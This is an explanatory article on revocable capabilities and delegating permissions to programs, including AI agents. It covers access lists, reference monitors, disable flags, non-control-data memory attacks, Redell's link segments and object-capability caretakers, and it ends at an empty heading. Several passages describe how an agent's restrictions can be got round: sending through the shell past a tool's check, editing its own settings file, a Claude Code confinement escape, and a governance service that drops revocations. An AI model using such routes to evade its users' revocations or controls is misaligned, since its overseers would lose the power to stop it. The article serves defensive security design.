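# Revocable capabilities for delegating permissions to software agents

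## What it means to delegate a permission and take it back

A revocable capability is a permission that someone gives a program and can later take back, whether or not the program cooperates. The subject belongs to access control, the part of computer security that deals with what each person or program may do to particular files, devices and services. The subject dates back to the 1960s, when several people began to run programs on one computer at the same time, and it has become pressing again now that people let software agents handle their mail, money and documents.

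Suppose a woman who is going away lets a program read her mailbox and send mail from it for a week. On the second day, she learns that it has been replying to people she meant to answer herself. She wants to stop it from sending mail but let it keep reading, because it also writes her a daily summary. Its next attempt to send should fail, whether the program is faulty, an intruder has taken it over, or it is doing just what its maker intended.

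Many of the terms used here come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. The woman is one principal and the program is another. A permission is one particular form of access, so reading the mailbox and sending from it are two permissions. When she passes one of her permissions to the program, she delegates it, which Saltzer and Schroeder call propagation. She may pass on less access than she has, such as reading and sending but not deleting the mailbox, and this is called attenuation. Revocation is the withdrawal of access that the system had earlier authorized. It has worked if later attempts to use that access fail.

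She could also give the program her password. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls that impersonation. It reserves the word delegation for arrangements in which the giver can revoke one grant without touching any other, and the record of each use shows who acted. A shared password meets neither condition. To cut the program off on Tuesday, she would have to change the password, which would stop the reading as well as the sending and lock out her own phone until she typed in the new one. The mail server's log would also show her name against every message the program sent. The draft lists seven things people rely on when they share something in ordinary life, including being able to take it back. The list comes from Marc Stiegler. The draft's editor, Alan Karp, recalls in the mailing-list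 thread *Delegation technologies* (2026) that Stiegler's version had six items because he forgot about revocation.

### Lists and keys

Most later accounts of access control start from the access matrix in Lampson's *Protection* (1971). This table has a row for each domain, roughly a running program with the powers it has, and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists the domain's rights over the object. In the mailbox example, the cell for the program and the mailbox contains "read, send", and revoking a right means erasing one word. Real systems do not store the full table because most of its cells are empty. They store it by column or by row, and revocation works differently in each case.

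Levy's *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* (1984) uses a mailbox to show two ways of storing a table of permissions that has a row for each user and a column for each object. Stored by column, the table becomes an access-control list kept with each object. On the mailbox's list, Fred and Molly may send, and Sandy may send and receive. The operating system looks up each requester there. Stored by row, the table becomes a list kept with each user. Fred's list has entries for two files, a process and the mailbox, and the mailbox entry gives him the right to send. Each entry is a capability, a small data structure that holds an object's identifier and the rights over that object. Programs can copy capabilities and pass them on, but the hardware or the operating system prevents programs from altering them, since a program that could rewrite the identifier and rights could give itself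 access to anything. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket, and presenting it proves the right to use the object it names.

The word "capability" dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT published a design for an operating-system supervisor. As Levy recounts in *Early Capability Architectures*, every process in their design had a list of capabilities and referred to each entry by its position. A process could create a subordinate with an empty list and use an operation called GRANT to copy chosen capabilities into it, specifying the access rights for each. It could later delete them with UNGRANT. One use was debugging, where an unfinished procedure might otherwise destroy its author's files. The design therefore already had attenuation and a kind of revocation, but UNGRANT deleted only one entry from one subordinate's list and left any other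 copies of the capability in place.

Levy compares the two arrangements to two ways of controlling access to a safe deposit box. The bank can keep a list of people who may open the box and check identities at the counter. The owner can then have an untrustworthy friend removed from the list. Or the bank can issue keys, which spare it this work and let the owner admit a friend without visiting the counter. But when she asks for a key back, she may not be able to tell whether the friend has copied it. For this reason, Levy credits the list with "simple guaranteed access removal".

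An access control list and a capability differ in where the right is recorded and who can change that record. If the mail server keeps a list, the woman can delete "send" from the program's line without the program's cooperation. With a capability, the program itself holds the right to send, and by Tuesday it may have passed a copy to a calendar program she has never heard of.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) accepts that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. This is true of the systems the paper considers, in which capabilities are references between software objects, but not of the 1966 supervisor, where a superior process could reach into its subordinate's list. The paper argues that the owner can still revoke the *access* by handing out a capability to an intermediary, later known as a caretaker,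 and then switching the intermediary off. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) says the supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke access relied on too narrow an analysis, which considered only who holds access to what and left out intermediaries that change their behaviour.

Lists are less simple than the bank counter suggests. Miller and colleagues observe that list-based systems in practice name user accounts rather than individual running programs. The woman's mail program very likely runs under her own account, in which case the list has no separate entry for it to remove. Lampson points out that many systems check the list only when a program opens a file, then give the program a capability for all later uses. Changing the list on Tuesday does not by itself affect a channel that the program opened on Monday.

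Revoking access also requires permission to edit the list. Lampson's basic rules let an owner add rights to an object but not remove them. He called it "an unresolved issue" whether an owner should be able to take access away, though he noted that most systems allowed it. His optional rule for removal included a "protected" mark that shielded one owner's access from another, so that a program under test could not shut out its own debugger. Saltzer and Schroeder add that to find out whether someone can reach a file, one must ask whether he can change the list, then whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. If the mail program can edit the mailbox's list, it can undo Tuesday's deletion by adding itself back.

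### The component that checks

Deleting "send mail" from an agent's list of permissions stops the mail only because some component checks the list before each message goes out. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* calls this component the reference monitor and defines it as the mechanism that enforces the system's specification of who may do what. The idea grew out of studies for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, and writers usually cite Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for it. A reference monitor is useful for revocation only if the program it controls can neither alter nor bypass it.

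The second condition is called complete mediation, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists among its design principles. The system must check every access to every object for authority. For the mailbox, this means checking every route by which a message can leave in the woman's name. If the mail server checks the program's requests but an older service accepts mail from the same account without a check, the program can still send mail through the older service after she revokes its permission on Tuesday. The solution is to send both routes through the same check or shut down the older one.

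The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the revocation to hold. Here it includes the code that makes the check, the storage that holds the record, the operating system under both, and whatever identifies the requesting program to the server. In an idealized system that Lampson describes, programs communicate only by messages, and the system identifies the sender by putting its number at the front of each message, where the sender cannot affect it. If senders supplied their own numbers, a program that had lost a permission could use the number of one that still had it.

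Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line. Inspection is necessary because ordinary use does not include attempts at improper access, so it does not reveal flaws that open unwanted paths. In the mailbox case, the mail program should be outside the trusted base. If revocation depends on that program working correctly, it fails when the program misbehaves, which is when the woman most needs it.

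### Six questions to put to any design

Designs for revocation differ a good deal in their machinery. The same six questions apply to all of them.

1. How soon does the withdrawal take effect? The natural answer is "at once", but Saltzer and Schroeder describe a real dilemma when an owner revokes access to a file that someone is using. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file has turned out to be sensitive, and cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. Distance adds a limit of its own. Bucci and colleagues require revocability only "modulo network partitions", since a server cut off from the network cannot learn of the change.

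2. Can it be partial? The woman wants to withdraw sending and leave reading alone. A list with separate entries for the two permits this. With copied capabilities, giving the program a weaker one on Tuesday achieves nothing while it still has the stronger one from Monday.

3. Can it single out one holder? If she has also let a second program send birthday greetings, stopping the first should leave the second working. This fails whenever both use the same credential.

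4. Does it reach those to whom the holder passed the permission on? Bucci and colleagues picture a chain in which Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and the resource's checker verifies every link before it acts on Dave's request. Lampson's matrix has a bit, the copy flag, that controls whether a holder may pass a right on at all. Bucci and colleagues think that flat bans of this kind backfire, because a holder can lend out its secret or relay requests for somebody else, and then the log no longer shows who did what. The two workarounds respond differently to revocation: cutting off the holder also cuts off anyone whose requests it relays, while a lent secret works for the borrower until the secret itself becomes invalid.

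5. What does it cost per use? A list requires proof of identity and a lookup for each request. Bucci and colleagues mention one implementation based on random tokens that needed a single table lookup for each delegation in the chain and one more for the request.

6. What must be trusted? Under a list, that is the list, the people who can edit it and the proof of identity. Under a capability with no other machinery, it is the holder's willingness to give every copy back, which is a poor thing to rely on.

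Checking permissions less often reduces lookups but can delay revocation. A mail server that caches the result of a permission check for ten minutes avoids many lookups, but it may accept mail from the program for up to ten minutes after the woman has withdrawn the permission.

### Four things that are not revocation

A program can ignore a request to stop. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that serve only to prevent mistakes, and they say it would be wrong to claim that a system with only such features provides any security. Requests to stop are in this category, as are written instructions to an AI agent. According to Bucci and colleagues, agents built on language models interpret their instructions loosely, especially those that restrict them. A request may still be worth making, since a well-behaved program can use it to finish tidily.

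Killing a process stops it from running but does not revoke its permission. In Lampson's message system, nobody can destroy a runaway process or force it to do anything, but it can do no damage beyond wasting resources, because other processes check the sender's number and ignore messages they have not agreed to accept. In the mailbox case, by contrast, the woman can kill the mail program on Tuesday and still find it sending again on Wednesday, because the machine restarted it overnight with the credential it had saved on disk. In the meantime, she also loses the daily summary, which she wanted to keep.

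Expiry ends a permission at a time fixed when it was granted, so a week-long grant doesn't help someone who needs to withdraw it sooner. Leases, which are shorter grants that lapse unless renewed, reduce the wait. Expiry also means a system has fewer revocations to keep track of, since Bucci and colleagues note that it can delete its record of a revoked delegation once the expiry date has passed.

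Revocation also doesn't undo what the program has already done. Monday's replies are in other people's inboxes, and the program may have copied whatever it read. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss controls that would stay attached to information after its release, for example to keep a tax adviser from passing a client's income on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They report that few computer systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. If the program has already submitted a reply when the woman withdraws the permission, whether the reply goes out depends on how late in the sending process the system last checks the permission.

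## Why a disable flag inside the process fails

The simplest way to make a permission revocable is to have the program store a yes-or-no value in its own memory and test it before each action. This value is a disable flag. For the woman's mail program, a programmer could write one in a few lines:

```
enabled = true                  # runs when the program starts

to revoke:
    enabled = false

to send a message:
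    if enabled is false, refuse
    hand the message to the mail server
```

When she presses a "stop sending" button on Tuesday, it sets `enabled` to false and the program refuses the next message. The daily summary still arrives, because reading the mailbox doesn't use these lines. The design does well on several of the six questions. It takes effect at the next message, it withdraws only sending, and each test takes a single memory read. But it puts the whole program inside the trusted base, because one process (a running program together with its memory) holds the flag, tests it and keeps the credential that the mail server accepts.

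### Failures that need no attacker

The test covers only the messages that pass through it. Suppose the programmer later adds code that retries the previous night's failed messages by contacting the mail server directly. That code never reads the flag, so it keeps sending after Tuesday. This is a lapse in complete mediation, and it becomes more likely as a program gains more ways to act. AI agents have many ways to act because they work through tools, some of which can do the work of others. A test inside an agent's "send mail" tool doesn't affect messages the agent sends by typing a command into the shell, the program that runs other programs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, therefore asks for limits on network traffic that apply to the agent's process, so that they cover the shell and every other tool.

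The flag can also fail because testing it and acting on the result are separate steps, and a program that does several things at once can do something else in between. If the woman presses the button just after the program has read `enabled` as true, the message still goes out. One stray message may not matter much, but the same kind of gap can do serious damage elsewhere. *Breaking the Coupling* (2026) reports a search of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for data races, in which two threads of execution use the same stored value without coordinating and the outcome depends on which gets there first. The search found 59 harmful races, of which 13 could affect critical decisions in kernel modules and 39 could corrupt critical kernel state or stored data. One involved a read-only flag in the F2FS file system. Without any attack, one thread told the storage device to discard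 areas that still held people's files while another was carrying out a recovery and had not yet restored the flag.

The usual defence is a lock, which makes other threads wait until both the test and the action have finished. With a lock in the mail program, the button would take effect either before a given message was sent or after it, but the woman might have to wait for a slow mail server before her revocation registered.

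A disable flag can also fail because old copies of it remain in use. A background worker that started on Monday with `enabled` set to true will keep using that value after the flag changes elsewhere. Operating systems also let a process duplicate itself and its memory, after which each duplicate has its own flag. In the mailing-list thread that Karp began, John Carlson describes a program that clears the variable through which it reaches an open file. If the program duplicated itself beforehand, the duplicate can still use the file. The remedy is to keep a single stored value and have every component read it again for each check.

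A restart can also undo the revocation. The first line of the program sets `enabled` to true every time the program starts, so an overnight restart cancels Tuesday's revocation. Saving the flag to disk prevents this, as long as the program loads the saved value before it sends anything and treats a missing or unreadable file as "false". Defaulting to "true" would keep the program working if the file were lost, but it would also silently cancel the revocation.

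A careful programmer can fix all of these faults from inside the program, though the fixes slow it somewhat and require some attention. Protecting the flag from other code that can write to the same memory is much harder.

### How the flag can change while the code stays the same

A program's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Some hold instructions and others hold data, such as the text of a message or a disable flag. In C and C++, which programmers still use for most operating-system kernels and browsers, the program is largely responsible for putting data in the right cells. Suppose it sets aside 100 cells for a subject line but doesn't check the line's length. A longer subject line will overwrite the neighbouring cells. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), an evaluation of a processor design with built-in memory protection, gives the example of a variable named "UserAuthenticated"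 stored next to such a space, where input that is too long can change it to true.

This kind of bug is called a buffer overflow. It is a type of memory corruption, in which input causes a program to write where it should not. An overflow may reach only the cells that follow the buffer, but other memory corruption bugs can reach almost any cell the program can write to.

After an attacker changes the flag in memory, the program reads "true" and sends the message, running only instructions that the programmer wrote, in an order that the programmer allowed. The best-known defences don't prevent this because they were designed for a different kind of attack. Most memory-corruption attacks used to change control data, the stored addresses that determine which instruction runs next, in order to divert the program to other code. Defenders responded with control-flow integrity, which checks that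 a program jumps only to places its code permits, and with memory from which the processor will not run instructions. A disable flag is non-control data, so changing it violates neither restriction.

### What researchers found when they tested real programs

For a long time, attacks that alter a program's data without diverting it to other code were widely thought to be rare in practice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested this belief in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*. They reviewed 126 public security advisories from 2000 to 2004 and counted 87 memory-corruption vulnerabilities, 73 of them in programs that provide services over a network. They then examined five server programs with known memory-corruption bugs: a file-transfer server, two web servers and two remote-login servers, one for the older Telnet protocol and one for SSH. In each, they looked for data that an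 attacker could alter in this way to defeat the program's security.

In all five programs studied, an intruder could alter data to gain the same privileges as by hijacking the program's control flow through the same bug. The data fell into four kinds: settings loaded at start-up, the user's identity, input the program had already checked, and yes-or-no values used to make decisions.

The SSH server most resembles the mail program. It kept a yes-or-no variable that recorded whether a visitor had logged in. When the researchers used the bug to change that variable, the server opened a session even though its password check had failed. However, they had altered the server to accept their data despite its wrong checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. The result is therefore good evidence that the decision to open a session depended on one variable, but weaker evidence about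 how easily an outsider could have changed that variable in the unmodified server.

Chen and colleagues had to understand each program in detail to attack it. Their attempt on the mail server Sendmail failed, which they attributed to knowing it less well than the other programs. They didn't regard the need for such knowledge as lasting protection, since a determined intruder can learn how a popular program works. The lifetime of the data was a more useful obstacle, because a value is exposed only between when the program stores it and when the program last uses it. Most candidate values were ruled out because the bug occurred too early or too late. Small changes would have stopped two of the five attacks. In the SSH server, for example, the fix was to reset the login variable to "false" on every round, after the vulnerable step and before the password check.

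That fix doesn't work for a disable flag. The SSH server can discard its stored answer because the password check will produce a fresh one. But the right value of `enabled` depends on what the woman decided on Tuesday, which the program can't work out again on Thursday. The program must either store the value for as long as it runs, which gives the flag about the longest lifetime a variable can have, or get it from outside the program.

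*Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reviews later research on such alterations. One group built a tool that constructed these attacks automatically, and every attack it produced got past control-flow integrity and non-executable memory. Two groups then showed that, given a suitable bug, altering data alone can make a program carry out any computation without leaving the paths its code allows.

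In 2023, Ye, Liu and colleagues presented a tool in *VIPER* for finding what they call syscall-guard variables, the values a program tests before it makes a sensitive request to the operating system, such as starting another program or deleting a file. Such a flag is hard to pick out by eye because it looks like any other number. One login function had more than ten integer variables, only one of which controlled access. The tool runs a program normally and records each point where the program can take one of two branches. It then reruns the program repeatedly, forcing a single branch the other way in each run, and checks for sensitive requests that did not occur in the normal run. When it finds one, it traces the value behind that branch and estimates how exposed the value is, based on its location in memory and the number of writes between storing it and using it.

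Ye and colleagues tried the tool on 20 programs and found 36 highly exposed variables in 14 of them. Nobody had previously reported 34 of these. The rating assumes that a program has some memory bug through which the value could change, and the researchers built complete demonstrations for only two programs. The tool covers only the branches that its test inputs reach, so the 20 programs may well contain more such flags than it found. Defenders can use the results as a short list of bytes to protect.

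In an earlier case, Internet Explorer's scripting engine checked a single variable before running untrusted code without prompting the user, so changing that variable was enough to let the code run. Operating systems have the same weakness. Directly changing the Windows kernel's record of a process can raise that process's privileges, and *Hypervisor-Based Active Data Protection for Integrity and Confidentiality of Dynamically Allocated Memory* (2018) describes a guard running beneath Windows that blocked such changes.

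Chong gives three reasons why ordinary software mostly hasn't solved this problem despite twenty years of warning. Thorough defences slow programs down too much, and one scheme for complete memory safety adds 116% to running time on average. Many defences need changes to existing software or hardware. Others cover only one or two types of attack. *ROLoad-PMP* (2026), which proposes a hardware defence of its own, makes much the same criticisms of earlier defences. It lists condition flags, configurations and policies among the data that attackers can corrupt to defeat a security check.

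### The same fault in a settings file

A program can re-enable itself without a memory bug if it is allowed to edit its own restrictions. Suppose the programmer follows the advice about restarts and saves `enabled` in a settings file. If the mail program has permission to write to the folder containing that file, perhaps because it stores attachments there, it can change "false" to "true" with an ordinary, permitted write. Neither a memory-safe language nor control-flow integrity would prevent that.

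The risk is greater for programs whose job is to write files, such as coding assistants. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026), a US government vulnerability database entry that draws on the vendor's advisory, before a fix in version 2.1.2, code confined by the assistant Claude Code could in some circumstances create a settings file that took effect outside the confinement at the next restart.

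The general defence is to store restrictions where the restricted program has no permission to write, and to protect the location as well as any file already in it. But settings files often hold both preferences and restrictions, so a program allowed to save a user's choice of colours may also be able to change its own limits. Keeping preferences and restrictions in separate files with separate permissions is safer.

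### The argument for a record and a check outside the program

The overwritten flag and the edited file fail for one reason, which can be set out in steps.

1. A revocation binds a program only if the program cannot change the record of it.
2. Code that can write anywhere in a stretch of memory can change any record kept there.
3. A faulty or hijacked program may be able to write anywhere in its own memory.
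4. A revocation that has to bind a faulty or hijacked program therefore needs a record outside the memory that the program can write.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, because if the program can turn "false" back into "true", the woman has only asked it to stop. Step 2 is also hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on step 3, a claim about real software for which the experiments on servers are the main evidence. They don't show that every bug allows arbitrary writes to memory. A buffer overflow may reach only adjacent memory, and a flag stored far from any buffer would survive it. But the woman doesn't know which bugs her mail program has, and its maker probably doesn't either, so she needs the revocation to hold whichever bugs they turn out to be.

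Suppose the woman moves the flag to a server that the mail program can read but cannot change, and the program checks the flag before each message. This protects the flag, but the program can skip the check or ignore the result and still send, because it holds a credential that the mail server accepts. So the check must also move out of the program and into a reference monitor such as the mail server, which can refuse the message whatever the program's memory contains.

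"Outside" here means anywhere the program can't write, which can be on the same machine. A table inside the operating-system kernel qualifies, since ordinary programs can't write to kernel memory. The record may still be the same yes-or-no value as before. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a design in which a component separate from the agent checks a kill switch each time it authorises an action.

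Moving the record outside stops the restricted program from altering it, but doesn't by itself fix the other failures. A mail server can also omit a check on one route, act on an old copy of the record or start up with the wrong default. The 59 races in *Breaking the Coupling* were in a kernel, which is outside every ordinary program. The woman also still has to trust whoever keeps the record, and that trust can be misplaced. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) considers a system in which users manage their agents through an outside service. An intruder who takes over that service or its database can drop a user's request to revoke an agent and still send back a confirmation. The user then believes that the agent has lost its permission when it hasn't. Still, a component that does little besides check permissions is easier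 to inspect for faults than a whole mail program.

### Safe languages, locked memory and honest mistakes

Someone could object that step 3 is false if the whole mail program is written in a memory-safe language such as Java. The language and its supporting software reject a write that falls outside the intended object, so an overlong subject line produces an error and leaves the flag unchanged. On this view, the program can't write to arbitrary memory, and the flag can stay inside the process.

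Safe languages largely prevent such overwriting, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they don't by themselves protect the flag in the pseudocode. `enabled` is an ordinary variable, and any part of the program that can name it can legally set it to true. A safe language helps only if the programmer also puts the flag inside an object that the restricted code can't reach into. The flag is then outside that code's control, though still in the same process. Language-enforced references of this kind make it possible to revoke access through an intermediary object.

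The guarantee also depends on everything beneath the program. A safe language usually relies on libraries and a runtime, the software that loads and runs its programs, and parts of both are often written in C or C++. It also depends on the hardware. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, Govindavajhala and Appel heated a computer's memory chips with a lamp, and the resulting errors had a high probability of subverting the type system on which Java's memory safety rests. Few intruders have the physical access this attack requires, and Chen and colleagues say that hardware faults suggest only a potential threat. The 116% slowdown that Chong reports is a weaker objection to safe languages than it may appear, because it comes from adding checks to existing C programs, not from writing software in a safe language from the start.

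Another reply is that the danger is real but can be prevented by locking the memory. Processors manage memory in blocks called pages and can mark a page read-only, so that any attempt to write to it fails. Chen and colleagues suggest this for settings that load at start-up and rarely change. But a disable flag has to change when the woman revokes the permission, so something must be able to unlock the page. If the mail program can unlock it, so can an attacker who hijacks the program.

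Designs that depend on write protection therefore give another component control over unlocking the memory. *Camouflage* (2019), a defence for the Linux kernel on ARM processors, assumes an attacker who can use a kernel bug to read and write kernel memory but can't alter write-protected memory. According to the paper, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, can enforce that restriction by locking the registers and tables that control memory. In *Neverland* (2019), the processor keeps a small table of memory ranges and their permissions, and an extra bit locks each entry once the kernel has set it up. This works well for read-only data in one continuous block, but kernel modules loaded later are scattered through memory and would take dozens of entries to protect. Locked entries also don't suit a disable flag, because its value has to be able to change.

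Making a record read-only can still leave a gap, because programs often find a record by following a pointer, a stored address, which may itself be in writable memory. A bug could then direct the program to a false record without changing the true one. *ROLoad-PMP* addresses this by giving read-only regions keys. A sensitive load succeeds only if the data comes from read-only memory with the expected key, so a false record in writable memory fails to load.

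For the mail program, the most practical version is a memory page that a separate supervising process can write and the mail program can only read. The woman's button tells the supervisor to change the flag. The mail program sees the change at its next test, and a stray write inside the program can't reverse it. This write protection improves on the original flag and takes little effort to add. It works because the power to change the flag has moved outside the program, as the argument requires. But the check is still inside the program, so any route that omits the test still ignores the flag, and a hijacked program can still act without checking it.

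The remaining objection is that all this is excessive, because most programs aren't hijacked. The woman's program may be answering the wrong people only because its maker misjudged what she wanted, and a flag will stop that.

A disable flag is often enough. It is easy to add and quick to test, and a program that knows it has lost a permission can save its drafts, stop composing replies and tell its user what it left unfinished. An outside check adds a step to every action, so where nothing worse than a misunderstanding is likely, the flag may be sufficient. But unintentional faults can also defeat a flag. The retry feature that skipped the test and the race in the file system were both honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues recall their own earlier finding that a single bit flipped by a temporary hardware error could make a server program accept a login it should have refused.

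The woman also can't tell on Tuesday which kind of fault she has, because she sees replies she didn't write whether the program has misunderstood her or someone else controls it. She can use the flag and the outside check together, so that the mail program stops itself if it is working properly and the mail server rejects its messages if it isn't.

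## Revoking through an intermediary object

A caretaker can serve as a check outside the program. It is an intermediary object that forwards the program's requests to a resource until the caretaker's creator switches it off. In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) compared caretakers with several other arrangements while looking for a way to withdraw capabilities after they had spread through a system.

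Redell had in mind a "computer utility", a large machine that the public would share like an electricity supply. People would rent data and programs to one another, sometimes through middlemen, without necessarily trusting anyone involved. Owners needed a way to take access back when trust changed, such as when an employee left a company or a renter fell behind with the bill.

He set the problem in a hypothetical system that combined features of several real ones, in which programs could freely copy capabilities and pass them on. Suppose Alice gives Bob a capability to read and write a file, and later decides that he should only read it. Sending him a read-only capability doesn't help, because he and anyone he has given copies to can keep using the original. Copying works well while Alice's trust in Bob stays the same, but it becomes a problem when her trust falls, because "privileges once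 granted can never be revoked".

### Redell's alternatives

Redell first looked for remedies that left the capability mechanism largely unchanged. One was the caretaker, which he described as a standard "escape hatch" in protection systems. Alice creates a separate domain that holds the capability for the file, and she gives Bob only the right to call that domain. But calling a domain to read one word of memory could take far more work than the read itself. Bob's programs would also have to change, because calling a domain was a different operation from reading a file. And if Alice wanted Bob and Carol to have separately revocable rights, she would have to create a caretaker for each of them or have a shared one tell its callers apart and record what each could do, duplicating work the system's own protection already did.

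Alternatively, Alice could control Bob's domain, including its memory, and weaken every copy of the capability she found there. Bob would have to trust her completely, which rules this out between strangers. She would also have to stop Bob's programs first so that they couldn't move copies around during the search. Even then, some copies may already have reached domains she doesn't control. To prevent that, she would have had to restrict Bob's communication with everyone else from the start.

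A copy flag removes the need for a search, because Alice can put a single uncopyable capability in Bob's memory and later weaken it there. But if programs pass capabilities to one another by copying them, Bob can't pass this one even to a program he calls to work on the file. Redell judged such capabilities "virtually useless".

A file's owner can revoke anyone's capability for it, whether or not the two trust each other. To withdraw only some rights, however, the system would have to suspend all other activity and search every domain's memory. Withdrawing all rights takes much less work. The owner changes the file's identifier and receives a new capability, but everyone else loses access at once because their capabilities contain the old identifier. Ownership is also little help to a recipient who has passed access on. If Bob has let Dave use the file, Bob ought to be able to stop Dave,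 but making Bob an owner would also let him cut off people who got their access from Alice.

Most of these difficulties arise because copies of the capability spread, so Redell's remaining option was for Alice to keep the capability and give Bob a pointer to it. An address in Alice's memory means nothing in Bob's, and giving Bob access to her memory would expose whatever else she kept there. Redell therefore narrowed the pointer to a single storage location, or slot. Alice can revoke Bob's access by erasing the slot, but Bob still has the pointer, so he can use any other capability she later stores there. The simplest way to ensure she never reuses a slot is to create a tiny new block of memory, which Redell called a link segment, for each grant.

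### Link segments and the intersection rule

A link segment can replace a caretaker that only forwards requests, and it avoids the overhead of calling a domain. Redell found that it wouldn't work safely on an unmodified system. Bob's program would have to know how many links lay between it and the file, and it couldn't tell a link from a target that contained a capability. If the program stopped one step early, by mistake or on purpose, it would get a copy of the capability inside the link and could keep using that copy after Alice revoked Bob's access. In a chain of several links, only the link next to the file would hold rights over the file. Whoever controlled any other link could break the chain but couldn't, for example, remove write access while leaving read access.

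His solution was a new type of capability, which he called "indirect". When a program uses one, the system follows it to the capability stored in the link, and repeats this until it reaches a capability for an ordinary object. At each step, it drops any right missing from the capability it has just followed, so the resulting capability has only the rights that appear in every capability along the chain. The system uses this capability to carry out the operation but never gives it to the program. Copying an indirect capability copies only the pointer, so every copy leads through the same link.

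To give Bob access that she can revoke, Alice takes five steps:

1. She creates a link segment.
2. She converts a capability for that segment into an indirect capability.
3. She copies her own full capability for the file into the link.
4. She reduces the rights in that copy to the ones Bob should have.
5. She gives Bob the indirect capability.

Alice also keeps an ordinary capability for the link, which lets her change what it contains. She can withdraw a right by repeating step 4 with a smaller set, or withdraw everything by destroying the link. Bob can't undo either change, because he can use the capability in the link but can't write to the link itself.

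Bob can give Carol access the same way, by storing a copy of his indirect capability in a new link of his own, and Carol can do the same for Dave. Suppose the file is a sign-up list and the three holders' rights change over a week.

| Day | Alice's link | Bob's link | Carol's link | Bob can | Carol can | Dave can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | read, write | read, write | read | read, write | read, write | read |
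| Tuesday | read | read, write | read | read | read | read |
| Wednesday | read | write | read | read | nothing | nothing |
| Thursday | read, write | write | read | read, write | write | nothing |
| Friday | destroyed | write | read | nothing | nothing | nothing |

When Dave reads the list on Monday, the system follows his capability through Carol's link, Bob's link and Alice's link. All three allow reading, so the read succeeds. A write would fail because Carol's link doesn't allow writing. On Tuesday, Alice removes write permission from her link, so Bob and Carol can no longer write to the list.

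On Wednesday, Bob decides that Carol should add names without seeing the existing ones, so he removes reading from his link. Carol now has no access, because Alice has already withdrawn writing. On Thursday, Alice allows writing again. Redell describes only reductions, but Alice still has her full capability and can copy it into the link again. Carol can now write, but Dave still has no access because Bob's link allows only writing and Carol's allows only reading. On Friday, Alice destroys her link, leaving Bob, Carol and Dave without access.

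Alice can't cut off Carol without also cutting off Bob, because she controls only her own link. She has to ask Bob to revoke Carol's access alone.

In the 2026 mailing-list thread about delegation, Matt Rice argued that revocation is only attenuation continued until no rights remain. Karp replied that he couldn't think of a system that attenuates a capability after granting it, so revocation needed its own mechanism. Link segments come close to being such a system. Alice can remove the rights that Bob's indirect capability gives him one at a time until none are left, without changing the capability itself.

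Redell also saw problems with link segments. Alice has to carry out several separate operations and can get one wrong. For example, if she stored the indirect capability from step 2 in its own link, the system would loop forever trying to follow it. The scheme would also fill memory with tiny segments and require the system to follow a chain at every access. Special hardware could cache recently used chains, but it would have to allow for the possibility that any write to memory had changed a link. Redell concluded that the underlying system should provide revocation itself, which would make it easier to use, harder to misuse and easier to speed up.

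### Caretakers in programming languages

Some programming languages made the caretaker practical again. In an object-capability language, a program consists of objects, each with its own code and data. One object can affect another only by sending it a message through a reference, and no object can forge a reference, so a reference serves as a capability. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives a short caretaker in one such language, E. In outline, it works like this:

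```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true

    caretaker, on receiving any request:
        if enabled is false, refuse
        forward the request to target
        return target's answer

    gate, on receiving "disable":
        enabled = false

    return caretaker and gate
```

The woman with the mail program can make one caretaker for an object that only reads the mailbox and another for an object that only sends mail from it. She gives the program both caretakers and keeps both gates. If she later disables the gate for sending, the program can still read the mailbox to write her daily summary.

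This caretaker avoids Redell's complaint about changing Bob's programs. It accepts a request of any name and passes it on, so the mail program can use it exactly as it would use the real object. It also has less overhead than a caretaker domain, because sending a message between two objects in the same process usually takes far less processing than switching domains.

The variable `enabled` is a disable flag like the one a faulty mail program could ignore or overwrite when it held the flag itself. Here, the language lets only the caretaker and the gate access the variable. The program never receives a reference to the real mailbox, so skipping the check would not give it access.

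An earlier version in E, by Miller and Shapiro, revokes access without a flag by replacing the caretaker's reference to the target with an empty value, so the caretaker has nowhere to forward requests. The version with a flag is more convenient if the woman may want to restore access, because Miller's gate also accepts a request to enable the caretaker again.

JavaScript has a built-in equivalent. A proxy is an object that intercepts operations on another object, its target. The function `Proxy.revocable` creates a proxy and a function that revokes it. Before revocation, reading a property or calling a method on the proxy has the same effect as doing so on the target, unless the proxy's creator has supplied code that changes this. After revocation, these operations raise an error. Revocation is permanent, so restoring access requires a new proxy.

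Redell wanted the underlying system to provide revocation, for speed and to prevent badly formed chains. Miller disagrees because everyone on a system depends on the code underneath it, so a mistake there puts everyone at risk. Only the person using a caretaker (the intermediary object) relies on it, and a mistake in it can do limited damage because it holds little access of its own. Programmers can also write caretakers for purposes the system's designers never considered, such as forwarding only certain requests.

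### A leak, and the membrane that stops it

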